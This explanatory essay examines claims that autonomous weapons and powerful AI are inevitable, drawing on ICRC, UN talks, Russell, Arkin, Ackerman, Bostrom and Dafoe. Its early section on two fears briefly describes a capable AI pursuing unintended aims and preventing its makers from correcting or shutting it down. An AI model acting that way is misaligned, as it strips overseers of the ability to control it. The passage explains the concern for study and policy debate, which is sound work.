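# The belief that killer robots are inevitable, and the strategy of steering AI toward beneficial use

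## What does it mean to call killer robots inevitable?

Autonomous weapons, popularly called "killer robots", select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. Governments have discussed since 2014 whether to ban or restrict them, but some technologists believe that somebody will build them whatever any one person, company or country decides, so the talks cannot change the outcome. Others make the same claim about powerful AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work. (Related terms are artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and superintelligence.) Many who hold either belief conclude that trying to halt the technology wastes money and talent that should go into making it safe and useful. Whether they are right depends in part on what they mean by "inevitable" and which machines they have in mind.

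### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon works like a motion-sensor porch light. The owner switches the light on and goes to bed, and a burglar, a neighbor or a cat can set it off. The owner has chosen what kind of thing will trigger the light, but not which visitor or when. In an autonomous weapon, software compares what the sensors detect with a "target profile", such as the shape of a military vehicle or the movement of a person, and the weapon uses force if they match. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, stresses in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user. By this standard, a landmine is a rudimentary autonomous weapon, although it contains no AI.

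Weapons differ in how much they leave to people. The operator of a remotely piloted drone picks the target and fires. In other systems, software finds and proposes targets, and a person approves each strike. A third kind attacks on its own while a person watches and can call the attack off. Many warships carry guns of this type, which shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could aim. A fourth kind attacks with nobody watching, or with nobody able to step in quickly enough to matter. The term "autonomous weapon" covers the last two kinds, which can fire without a person approving each strike.

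According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a drone that only navigates by itself is not an autonomous weapon, and neither is a missile that locks on to a target someone has already chosen. The ICRC also objects to saying that machines make the "decision" to attack, because a human always decides to launch the weapon, though not exactly what it will hit, where or when. It reports that, with the major exception of mines, almost all the autonomous weapons that militaries use today have a human supervisor who can intervene, and most operate only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers.

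Governments have sought a shared definition of killer robots under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that all the others support. A draft from the treaty's expert group, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers any combination of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. The group's chair later told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its final report,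 including a characterization of these weapons, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The agreed wording, as InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) gives it in Greek, is close to the draft.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for a ban, excludes missile defenses in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) because they target missiles and not people, but the ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons. By the ICRC's definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades, so the claim of inevitability is about a narrower class: mobile, AI-guided weapons that seek out people and vehicles, used widely and in places where civilians live. The ICRC sees militaries moving that way, investing in swarms and in "loitering" munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. It is hard to tell how far they have gone, because public information often does not reveal how much a human took part in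 a given strike. In *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, activists say that a few armed forces or groups have already deployed drones that can strike independently, but widespread rollout has not happened.

### Two fears that "Terminator" talk merges

In the *Terminator* films, a software system called Skynet becomes conscious, turns on humanity and sends robots to kill. Russell complains that journalists who illustrate stories about autonomous weapons with these robots mislead readers into thinking that the weapons are science fiction and that the problem is a machine that hates people. He compares the weapons to a chess program. Once programmers have written and started it, the program picks the moves, often in positions nobody has seen before. It does this without malice or self-awareness, and a weapon can pick targets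 without them too.

The fear about autonomous weapons is that they will kill as ordered. Russell's worst case involves no malfunction. He imagines small, cheap armed quadcopters, a million of which could fit in a regular shipping container, and someone wiping out a million people by typing a command and pressing "return".

A different fear is that an AI system might act against its makers' wishes, pursuing aims that nobody meant to give it, and that people could not correct it or switch it off. Such a system would not need to be conscious or carry a weapon. The worry grows with capability, because a weak system that misbehaves is a nuisance, but one that outperforms human experts might be able to prevent them from intervening. Safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, rather than more capable.

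People confuse the two partly because both camps talk about "losing control". When the ICRC warns of a loss of human control over the use of force, it means that the person who activates a weapon cannot know whom it will strike. AI researchers who warn of a loss of control mean that the makers can no longer stop or redirect the system. A landmine involves the first kind of loss but not the second. The two overlap somewhat, because a weapon that kept learning in the field might change what it treats as a target. To prevent this, the CCW expert group's draft says states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention.

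The same arguments about inevitability appear in both debates because the situations are similar. Several rivals expect a large advantage from the technology, and each fears coming second. Much of the know-how is general and has civilian uses. Most of the parts Russell lists for an autonomous weapon, such as hobby aircraft and the tracking software in self-driving cars, already existed for other purposes. Any rival considering dropping out can also reason that the others will continue.

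The cases differ in what the customer wants. The buyer of an autonomous weapon wants it to kill, so making it more reliable does not remove what its opponents object to. Its defenders answer that reliability still has value. Russell reports that American and British delegates at the CCW generally contend that automated target identification can reduce the risk to civilians. By contrast, nobody wants an AI system they cannot control. A company that was sure its system would escape would have little reason to switch it on, and winning a race is no benefit if the result harms the winner along with everyone else. The danger arises because people want powerful AI and may misjudge whether they can control it, or may accept some risk of losing control to stay ahead.

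Stopping autonomous weapons and stopping uncontrollable AI are therefore different problems. A ban on autonomous weapons would require states to give up something they want. No state wants uncontrollable AI, but an agreement against it could still mean giving up something they all want, if the two come together.

### Two meanings of "inevitable"

The word covers two claims that people rarely separate:

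- *Inevitable for one actor:* someone will build the technology even if this person, company or country abstains.
- *Inevitable for all together:* someone will build the technology even if the main actors try jointly to prevent it.

The second claim is much stronger. If even a joint effort would fail, then one actor's abstention would presumably fail too, but a joint effort could succeed where one actor's abstention would fail. Suppose that ten countries could each build some weapon, and that each has a 30% chance of doing so within a given period, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of them builds it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If one country decides not to build the weapon, the chance that at least one of the other nine does is 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96%, so the weapon is nearly inevitable whatever that country does alone. If all ten instead reach an agreement that cuts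 each country's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one builds the weapon falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

The numbers are invented, and the 2% is based on the assumption that the agreement works. A real treaty might be so hard to verify that each country's chance stayed near 30%, in which case the weapon would be inevitable in both senses. The 97% and the 96% don't show whether a treaty would work. The calculation also treats the ten countries as independent, but rivals respond to one another. One country's restraint might calm the others, which would lower the overall chance by more than one percentage point, or it might tempt them to press an advantage.

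In October 2026, A News reports, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument regulating autonomous weapons. In November, the CCW's review conference agreed only to two more years of expert work, after major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, had opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. This is good evidence that a few states can block a joint attempt to regulate these weapons when decisions require consensus, but it is weak evidence that such an attempt would fail, because the main military powers have yet to make one.

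A skeptic can answer that they never will, and that this makes killer robots inevitable enough. The skeptic may be right, but that is a forecast about politics rather than technology. It can also help to bring itself about, since diplomats and voters who believe it have less reason to try.

### The argument in steps

Most versions of the case for inevitability, together with the practical conclusion that people draw from it, come down to the following:

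1. The capability is feasible.
2. Strong actors want it.
3. No one can stop them all.
4. So abstaining changes nothing.
5. So effort should go into steering the technology toward safe and beneficial uses.

A critic can challenge each step separately, and someone who accepts the first two has not thereby accepted the fifth.

Step 1 is well supported for weapons. All the component technologies existed by 2015, according to Russell. The ICRC points out that war is a hard setting for such machines because enemies hack them, feed them false signals and set out decoys, so being able to build a weapon does not mean being able to use it lawfully. That may not deter a determined buyer, since Russell thinks a weapon that works 80% of the time would be perfectly adequate by military standards. Step 1 is less certain for powerful AI, because experts still disagree about how close it is.

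On step 2, the demand is clear. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that his government saw big advantages in these weapons and no convincing case for new restrictions. But what states want can change with what they believe about the consequences. Russell made this kind of case to governments, arguing that cheap, mass-produced killing machines would amount to a new class of weapons of mass destruction, which would be a disaster for the security of the states now developing them. A News reports that the UN human rights office has also warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals. If strong states came to share that view, step 2 would weaken without any change in the technology.

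The two meanings of "inevitable" make Step 3 ambiguous. "No one can stop them all" is very plausible if it means that no single actor can, but far more doubtful if it means that the main actors together could not. Step 4, as advice to one engineer or one company, needs only the weaker reading, while Step 5 needs the stronger one when it is offered as advice to the whole world. An argument that begins with the weaker reading and ends with a recommendation to governments has switched between the two.

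Even on the weaker reading, step 4 also assumes replaceability, the idea that if one person or firm refuses to do the work, another will do it with the same result. The replacement would have to be about as good and about as quick. Where skilled people are scarce, a refusal may cause delay, which can be valuable even to people who think the outcome is fixed. Some people also refuse for reasons that do not depend on results. In 2016, as Russell recounts, Roger Carr, then chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, called it "fundamentally wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill and pledged that BAE would not do so. He could make that pledge without believing that his competitors would follow.

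As for step 5, the failure of a total halt would not show that steering works, and steering might speed up the technology it is supposed to control. States also have options besides halting and steering. The ICRC asks them to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict or that target people directly, and to strictly limit the design and use of all others. A government could adopt that program while believing that some autonomous weapons will remain.

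## Why do some technologists expect autonomous weapons to be built regardless?

Some people who expect armies to build autonomous weapons welcome the prospect, while others would ban the weapons if they could. Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech roboticist who has designed software meant to keep armed robots within the laws of war, has mixed views. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he writes that "the trend is clear": wars will continue, and autonomous robots will end up fighting in them. In a HuffPost interview, *How can we improve the act of killing?*, he said this was because the weapons offer a significant tactical advantage and in many cases already exist. Yet in a guest post for IEEE Spectrum, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he wrote that he was "not averse to a ban" and only thought it premature. He advised campaigners to ask for a moratorium,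 although he found even that hard to imagine unless somebody could show that the weapons clearly violate the laws of war.

Arkin mainly predicts what governments will choose. Other writers argue, for technical reasons, that governments could not stop the weapons even if they wanted to.

### The short step from civilian technology

In July 2015, AI researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons in the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Within days, Evan Ackerman, the robotics editor of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, answered that a ban could not work because the barriers to developing such systems are "just too low". Business Insider's *Here's why we should be building killer robots* quoted the line. Ackerman had already called a ban a mistake in 2012, in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, when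 the campaign group Human Rights Watch proposed one.

His main example, according to Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots*, is the quadcopter. Companies that want delivery drones are paying for longer endurance, more autonomy and bigger payloads, which armies also want. He thought it possible that small commercial quadcopters were already as advanced as small military ones, and far cheaper. Much of the software carries over too. A program that recognizes people so a drone can avoid them could also steer it toward them. In Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, made a broader version of the same point. He sympathized with a ban on moral grounds but found it hard to see how one could happen, because any AI research could end up being used for war.

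The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman expect weapons to become autonomous in small steps. Their 2013 essay, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls automation in weapons "frankly inevitable", partly because technology in general is becoming more automated, from self-driving cars to financial trading. It also cites the quickening pace of military operations and political pressure to protect both soldiers and civilians. Anderson and Waxman imagine a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town. At first it only spots enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. In the next version, the robot starts the attack itself and the soldier can veto it. Later it may request authorization only when it estimates that civilian harm would exceed some level. These steps could produce a killer robot without anyone setting out to build one, and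 a ban would have to draw a line somewhere between them.

This is good evidence that many people can build an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't show that armies will build them in large numbers. Civilian chemistry and biology also supply much of what a weapons program needs, yet the signatories of the 2015 letter point out that chemists and biologists supported treaties that "successfully prohibited" chemical and biological weapons. The Vice article rejects the comparison, arguing that killer robots face virtually no barriers. No treaty could keep a determined hobbyist from arming a drone, but an army that wants a hundred thousand of them needs a budget, factories, tests and trained units, which are harder to hide and easier for a government to forbid.

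### Speed and jammed radio links

Navies automated their missile defenses because they needed speed, and Anderson and Waxman expect the same need to lead to automated weapons on aircraft. A fighter without a pilot on board can turn more sharply and react faster than a person can follow, so its weapons would have to work just as fast, especially against equally automated enemy aircraft. Because fighters also attack ground targets, automation designed for air combat may spread to ground attacks. Arkin adds other attractions, including lower cost, longer range and endurance, and immunity to chemical and biological weapons.

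Armies have another motive to build autonomous weapons, which is that an enemy can jam remote links. Arkin gave an interviewer the example of Predator or Reaper drones, which human pilots fly by remote link, on a mission against a technologically sophisticated enemy that jams the link. He said the drones would then either circle until the link returned or fly home. If the mission were vital, however, a commander might want the drone to recognize the target and attack it without further human confirmation. Anderson and Waxman suggest that designers might deliberately remove the link so that an enemy could not jam or hack it. *Terminator Ethics* (2015) likewise lists faster decisions and less dependence on communications among the advantages, and it calls the robotization of armed forces "inevitable".

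The most widely accepted reason is military value. Even Russell told a reporter that autonomous weapons can be "incredibly effective", with faster reactions and better accuracy than soldiers, and he thought this was why the American and British militaries were pursuing them. An army would benefit from these weapons even if its rivals had none.

Speed matters most where machines fight machines, though, and civilians are often absent from those settings. Anderson and Waxman themselves expected that genuine autonomy in weapons would "probably remain rare for the foreseeable future", with special factors such as reaction speed driving the exceptions. Jamming matters in more places, because armies jam drones over towns as well as over the sea. It makes autonomy very tempting but not necessary, because the commander in Arkin's example can instead abandon the mission, use a different weapon, or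 have the operator pick out the target before the link fails.

### Low cost and easy copying

The 2015 letter called autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no expensive or hard-to-get materials, so the letter predicted that they would become "ubiquitous and cheap for all significant military powers to mass-produce" and would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market.

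Anderson and Waxman point out that the cheapest autonomous weapons would also be the worst. "Autonomous and unlawful is easy", they write, whereas it is difficult to build an autonomous weapon that is lawful in the hardest environments. A lawful weapon has to distinguish fighters from civilians, and its user or its software has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. A manufacturer who ignores these duties can sell something much simpler, such as a gun that shoots at anyone who appears to be firing a weapon, regardless of bystanders. Anderson and Waxman expect that someone will sell such a weapon for use in cities. American forces would refuse to field it but would still have to defend against it, perhaps at speeds that require more automation of their own.

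Low cost explains well how autonomous weapons would spread once somebody was producing them in bulk, but it explains much less well why anybody would have to start. Kalashnikov rifles became common because states manufactured them by the million and the surplus spread, not because individuals could make their own. If autonomous weapons follow the same path, a few large producers will have to decide to build them before a black market develops. Ackerman treats the low barriers as a reason not to bother with a ban, while the letter's signatories treat cheap mass production as a reason to impose one early.

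### How would an inspector know?

Arms control has mostly limited things that people can count or measure. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing journal, agreements commonly restrict weapons by their range or payload, and platforms (the vehicles that carry weapons) by where a state may station them. It is unclear whether an armed robot is a weapon or a platform. Autonomy also depends on software, which an inspector cannot see from outside.

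South Korea's sentry guns show why a ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. In an interview that GBH (2015) carried, Russell described robots in the Demilitarized Zone that could track a person from two miles away and kill with a high-powered rifle. In one mode a human has to approve the shot. "If you flip the switch, it's in automatic mode," he said. If he is right, the same gun could be permitted in one mode and prohibited in the other. A government could show inspectors the approval mode and switch it off after they leave, and on a networked drone it could do so with a software update.

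Anderson and Waxman point out that a weapon can be autonomous in effect while its designers believe that a person supervises it. If the supervisor has only a few seconds to decide and no other source of information, his veto means little. Whether the weapon counts as autonomous then depends on the supervisor's training and workload as well as on the program, so even full access to the code might not settle the question.

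Critics of the 2015 letter also objected to its wording, because the signatories wanted to ban only "offensive" autonomous weapons. IEEE Spectrum's *Ban or No Ban, Hard Questions Remain on Autonomous Weapons* argues that nobody can cleanly separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The University of Oxford's *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* gives the example of a country facing an attack by hundreds of small drones. The country would need its own swarm to stop them, and whether that swarm's software looks for machines or for people "is a matter of detail".

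These objections are serious for a treaty that allows the hardware but forbids operating it autonomously. They are weaker against limits on things outsiders can observe, such as the number of armed robots near a border or the explosive charge on a small drone. Such limits would also cover some weapons with human operators and miss some autonomous ones. No treaty on autonomous weapons exists, so the argument that verification is impossible has not been tested by actual inspections.

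One part of this argument has already weakened. Anderson and Waxman predicted that agreement on what counts as a prohibited autonomous weapon would be "unattainable", but in September 2026 the UN expert group on these weapons agreed on a characterization by consensus. Wording in a report commits governments to much less than a ban would, and the hard cases would come when officials tried to apply that wording to particular weapons.

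### Rivals who will not stop

Of the five reasons, rivalry comes closest to a claim that nobody can prevent the weapons. Anderson and Waxman deny that the United States could have kept the technology "in the box" by giving it up, since other states were also developing it. They doubt that a treaty would help, because it would attract governments with little interest in the weapons but have "little traction among those most likely to develop and use them". States that did sign could defect under cover of the technology's civilian uses. The Oxford essay compares the situation to the late 1940s, when the officials who equipped the American infantry could hardly have refused to develop a rifle of their own if a simple and effective one was on its way. The essay argues that "readiness for war cannot be wrong" until a universal ban has taken hold.

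In April 2026 Palantir, an American data-analysis company that supplies software to the US military, posted a 22-point summary of *The Technological Republic*, a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska. The fifth point, quoted in Drezner's *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, is that "A.I. weapons" will be built, that the only question is "who will build them and for what purpose", and that adversaries will not pause for "theatrical debates".

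The slogan is more plausible because "A.I. weapons" is a broad term. DW's *Palantir* (2026) reports that Maven, AI-powered software for finding targets, supplied data for numerous airstrikes during the war against Iran. If targeting software counts, AI weapons already exist. Autonomous weapons are a narrower category, and the post's only argument that they will be built is based on how adversaries are expected to behave.

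Palantir also sells what it says America must build. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, reads the point as an answer to employees who object to military work, and recalls that Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018 after staff protests. Palantir took over the work. This supports the claim that one firm's refusal rarely ends a program, but it does not show what would have happened if every capable firm had refused, or if the government had not wanted the software.

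Karp had been more careful the month before, in March 2026, when he spoke to Mathews (2026) for *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic were then in a dispute over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. Karp wanted the military to have "wide license", but said he would favor "very heavy" legal constraints "if we knew China and Russia and Iran wouldn't build them". He was confident that those countries would build them and use them against the United States, and he called this a fact rather than an opinion.

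By "them" Karp seems to have meant military AI products in general, so the remark covers more than autonomous weapons. He said when he would accept heavy restrictions, which he would have no reason to do if he thought the technology itself was unstoppable. His objection is that three governments will not hold back, and the word "knew" implies that he would want proof if they promised to. He offered no evidence about their intentions in the interview. He does think competitors can agree on limits in some cases. For the use of AI inside the United States, he suggested that Silicon Valley companies form a consortium and decide together what they would and would not do.

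### What the 2015 letter predicted

People on both sides of the debate quote the open letter, which more than 34,000 people have signed, as a prediction that killer robots are coming. Its best-known passage does sound like one. The signatories write that it will be "only a matter of time" before the weapons reach the black market, and that sentence has no conditions attached when read alone.

The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons presents a choice of "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting". It predicts that a race is "virtually inevitable" if "any major military power pushes ahead with AI weapon development", but leaves open whether one will. The signatories treat the likelihood of a race as the reason for a treaty, and conclude that governments should prevent the race with "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

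Karp and the letter's signatories describe much the same arms race, in which each side builds autonomous weapons because it expects the other to. The signatories think major powers could reach an agreement before the race begins, while Karp assumes America's adversaries would not. Their disagreement is about Chinese, Russian and Iranian policy, so better drones or software would not resolve it.

The letter's condition for an arms race has arguably been met. Major powers have pushed ahead with military AI since 2015, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* describes the United States and Russia, both top developers of AI weapons, as wanting fewer restrictions. If the letter is right, a race should now be under way. That would make the signatories' task harder, since they hoped to act before it started, but it would not show that the task is hopeless. States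 have sometimes limited weapons they already owned, and the letter doesn't claim that an arms race can never end.

### Ackerman's alternative, and the answers to it

Ackerman wrote that nobody could prevent armed robots "from existing", so the world needs a way to make them ethical. He also argued that they might fight better than people do. Soldiers follow rules of engagement, which tell them when they may use force, and he thought sensors could check many of the relevant facts, such as whether a person has a weapon, whether it is pointed at the robot, and whether it has fired. A robot could wait for more certainty than a frightened soldier would, because losing a machine matters less than losing a life. He compared the weapons to self-driving cars, arguing that a car only 5% more likely than its owner to keep him safe would already be worth using.

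He was replying to a letter with three prominent champions: Russell, who had the idea for it; Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who helped start it; and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the institute that organized it. They answer the claim that bans cannot work with the letter's list of precedents, which includes chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers. In Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Tegmark emphasizes that the signatories are "the AI experts who are building the technology" and that they want no part in its military use. Their refusal would matter if weapons makers depended on their labor, but it matters less if Lin is right, because an engineer who refuses to work on weapons and improves delivery drones instead may still be helping weapons development.

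Russell agreed with Ackerman that the weapons could be accurate. He thought AI researchers had better things to make, and he warned that disgust at robots that hunt humans could turn people against AI as a whole. Walsh responded to another critic, the philosopher Jai Galliott, who had recommended that the world welcome the weapons. In The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, Walsh lists Galliott's arguments that a ban is unnecessary, including that no robot can really kill without human intervention, and says he disagrees with him "profoundly".

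George Dvorsky, a signatory who wrote the Gizmodo article, objected that Ackerman had missed the proposal's scope. The letter targets weapons beyond meaningful human control, while Ackerman had pictured robots that obey rules set by people. Dvorsky worried about faster and cleverer systems fighting one another in ways no commander could follow. His reply narrows the disagreement but does not end it, because Ackerman's robot would still choose whom to shoot.

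The Vice article is otherwise friendly to Ackerman but finds two weaknesses in his argument. First, the futility of a ban "isn't really an argument against a ban," because laws that people break can still be worth having. Second, if software can tell civilians from fighters, it could advise human soldiers, which would bring much of the benefit without handing over the decision to fire.

Ackerman's plan also depends on the cooperation of the people who worry him most. He argued that a ban would fail because the real problem is "the willingness of humans to use technology for evil". But someone willing to break a treaty to kill civilians would be unlikely to install software that prevents it. Ethical programming could improve the conduct of armies that already try to obey the law, and Arkin makes a reasonable case that this would save lives. It would do little about warlords and terrorists,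 for whom the low barriers to building these weapons that Ackerman describes are most alarming.

### What armies have actually fielded

The strongest evidence comes from defenses against missiles and aircraft. The American Phalanx gun can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically, and Anderson and Waxman list it with the Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome as autonomous systems that human operators activate and can override. A critic of the open letter, writing in The Conversation, says that governments have spent billions on such weapons and suspects that the signatories limited their ban to "offensive" weapons because those governments would never give up the defensive ones. These systems support Arkin's remark that autonomous weapons already exist, but they are weak evidence that armies will send robots to hunt people, because they mostly shoot at objects and many of them operate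 at sea, far from civilians.

Russell describes what the Korean sentry guns can do. Anderson and Waxman wrote in 2013 that a lethal sentry robot designed in South Korea was reportedly close at hand and "might be used" near the border. Neither account describes a gun shooting a person in automatic mode.

The best-known report of autonomous weapons attacking people comes from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts described fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces of the UN-recognized government, with Turkish support, drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the panel's account that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" and other loitering munitions hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys and attacked them remotely. The panel named the Kargu-2 attack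 drone as its example of an autonomous system and said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

This wording does not establish that a robot chose to kill, although many readers took it as the first documented case. The "or" leaves open which machines attacked whom, and the sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do without a link but does not establish that they did it on that occasion. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from a law-of-war center at the US Military Academy, calls it a "possible use" and notes that the panel did not say for certain that the systems had killed anyone. Operators can also fly the Kargu-2 by hand, as KPBS (2021) reports, so its presence on a battlefield does not show whether it was operating autonomously.

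According to The Independent, the drone's Turkish manufacturer, STM, claims that it uses machine learning to select and engage targets and that 20 of the drones can work together. After the UN report drew attention, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Neither statement is strong evidence, because a company has commercial reasons to advertise autonomy to buyers and legal reasons to play it down after reports of killings. Libya remains a plausible case of autonomous attack, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

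In Ukraine, jamming has created a demand for *terminal guidance*. The pilot chooses a target through the drone's camera, the software locks on to it, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself even if the radio link fails. Under the Red Cross definition this is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has picked the target. It gives an army much of what Arkin wanted for his jammed Predator without leaving that choice to software, which counts against the idea that jamming forces armies to adopt full autonomy. But it also brings full autonomy closer, because a drone that can follow a chosen vehicle needs only software that does the choosing. An observer watching the strike could not easily tell whether a person or software chose the target, so manufacturers who claim their drones find targets unaided need evidence other than footage of a hit.

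In November 2026 the Associated Press carried activists' account that autonomous weapons had been used in select cases but not widely rolled out, which is still the broadest public summary. Campaigners for a ban have reason to stress how close the danger is, so their statement that mass use has not arrived deserves more trust than their claim about individual cases, for which the coverage gives no details. The absence of mass use also fits what Anderson and Waxman expected in 2013, when they called automation inevitable and genuine autonomy rare.

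## Why do some think powerful AI cannot be stopped?

People who call autonomous weapons inevitable can point out that the parts are cheap and ordinary. Powerful AI is harder to make because training the leading systems takes huge data centers and scarce experts. Only a small number of companies can attempt it, and governments know where to find most of them. Those who think nobody can stop powerful AI mostly argue instead that research will eventually reach every useful capability and that anyone who holds back will fall behind competitors.

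### Does research get everywhere in the end?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the first idea its best-known form in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where he called it the technological completion conjecture. He predicted that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He counts a technology as possible if physical laws and material constraints allow it. According to EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, he restated the idea in 2014, including in his book *Superintelligence*.

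The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines, which makes it more plausible. Bostrom expects that if every government stopped funding one line of AI research, people would still reach the capability, either through another technology or because general advances had made the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort" would be enough. Something similar happened in AI when researchers found that graphics processors, which chip makers had developed for video games, were good at training neural networks. A ban on AI research in 2000 would not have stopped these chips from improving.

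Bostrom accepted that the conjecture might be false and described two ways this could happen. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to reach. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues. A permanent worldwide ban on powerful AI would be an example of the second. The conjecture is true only if no such ban ever succeeds, so anyone who expects a ban to fail needs a separate reason for thinking so.

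The conjecture also includes no dates. Bostrom says that funding decisions can bring some capabilities sooner, and that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a very different time or not at all. A treaty that delayed powerful AI by a century would be consistent with his predictions. He adds that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. Even if the conjecture is true, it is therefore of little help to a government deciding what to do in the next ten years.

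Other writers have tried to supply the dates. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a historical essay by two Georgetown political scientists, traces these attempts back to Henry Adams. In the 1900s, Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but argues that a steeper curve always follows, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. His critic Theodore Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential.

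Fisher and Severini don't trust either method. They point out that in 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet. They argue that anyone who says human-level AI is approaching has to defend three assumptions: that intelligence can exist outside biology and people can recognize it, that past patterns will hold over the long term, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Anyone who calls the outcome inevitable has to be certain of all three.

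This is a good argument against certainty, but a weaker one against the view that powerful AI is merely likely. That view only requires exponential growth to last until somebody builds the system, and AI has improved a great deal since the essay appeared in January 2025. Even so, expecting the technology to be feasible soon is only the first step in arguing that it is inevitable, because the people who could build it might agree not to.

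### Competition as a filter

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, has developed a careful version of the second idea. He defends a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society. Many historians and sociologists reject that view because they can show that people chose between designs for reasons of taste, profit or politics. Dafoe thinks both sides can be right. He argues that choices matter a great deal within one company or one decade, but that military and economic competition narrows the range of outcomes over long periods and across many countries. He calls this mechanism "military–economic adaptationism".

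Competition between countries resembles natural selection. Countries try out different technologies and ways of organizing themselves, and those that find something useful for fighting or producing wealth grow stronger. They may conquer their rivals, outcompete them, or frighten them into copying. This can happen even if nobody wants the overall result. Small advantages add up. If one economy grows by 3% a year and another by 2%, the first will double in size relative to the second in about 70 years. A country can refuse a useful technology for a while, but it risks ending up poorer and weaker than countries that accepted it.

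In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad apply similar reasoning to inventions that countries adopt from abroad. They argue that when states compete, leaders fear attack or coercion and so become more willing to adopt policies that speed up the use of new technology. If this is right, the pace of adoption depends partly on politics, and calmer relations between states would slow it.

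Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, made competition part of the case that AI cannot be stopped. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1983 he called superhuman machine intelligence inevitable on technical grounds. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he also argued that people had so much to gain from such machines that they would stop at nothing to be first. Some people who worry about AI agree that the gains could be huge. Russell told a Senate hearing that AI with human-level abilities could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, which he called "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, notes that Russell did not explain at the hearing how he got the figure.

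Dafoe's mechanism is a strong reason to think that one country's refusal will not keep a useful technology out of the world, but a weaker reason to think that a joint refusal would fail. If every strong state held back, none of them would lose out to a competitor that went ahead. The mechanism also favors technologies that help their owners, and an AI system that escaped its makers' control would not help them, although they might find this out too late. A few companies and governments may make the main decisions about powerful AI within several years, and Dafoe himself thinks choices matter at that scale.

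### A race in which caution costs speed

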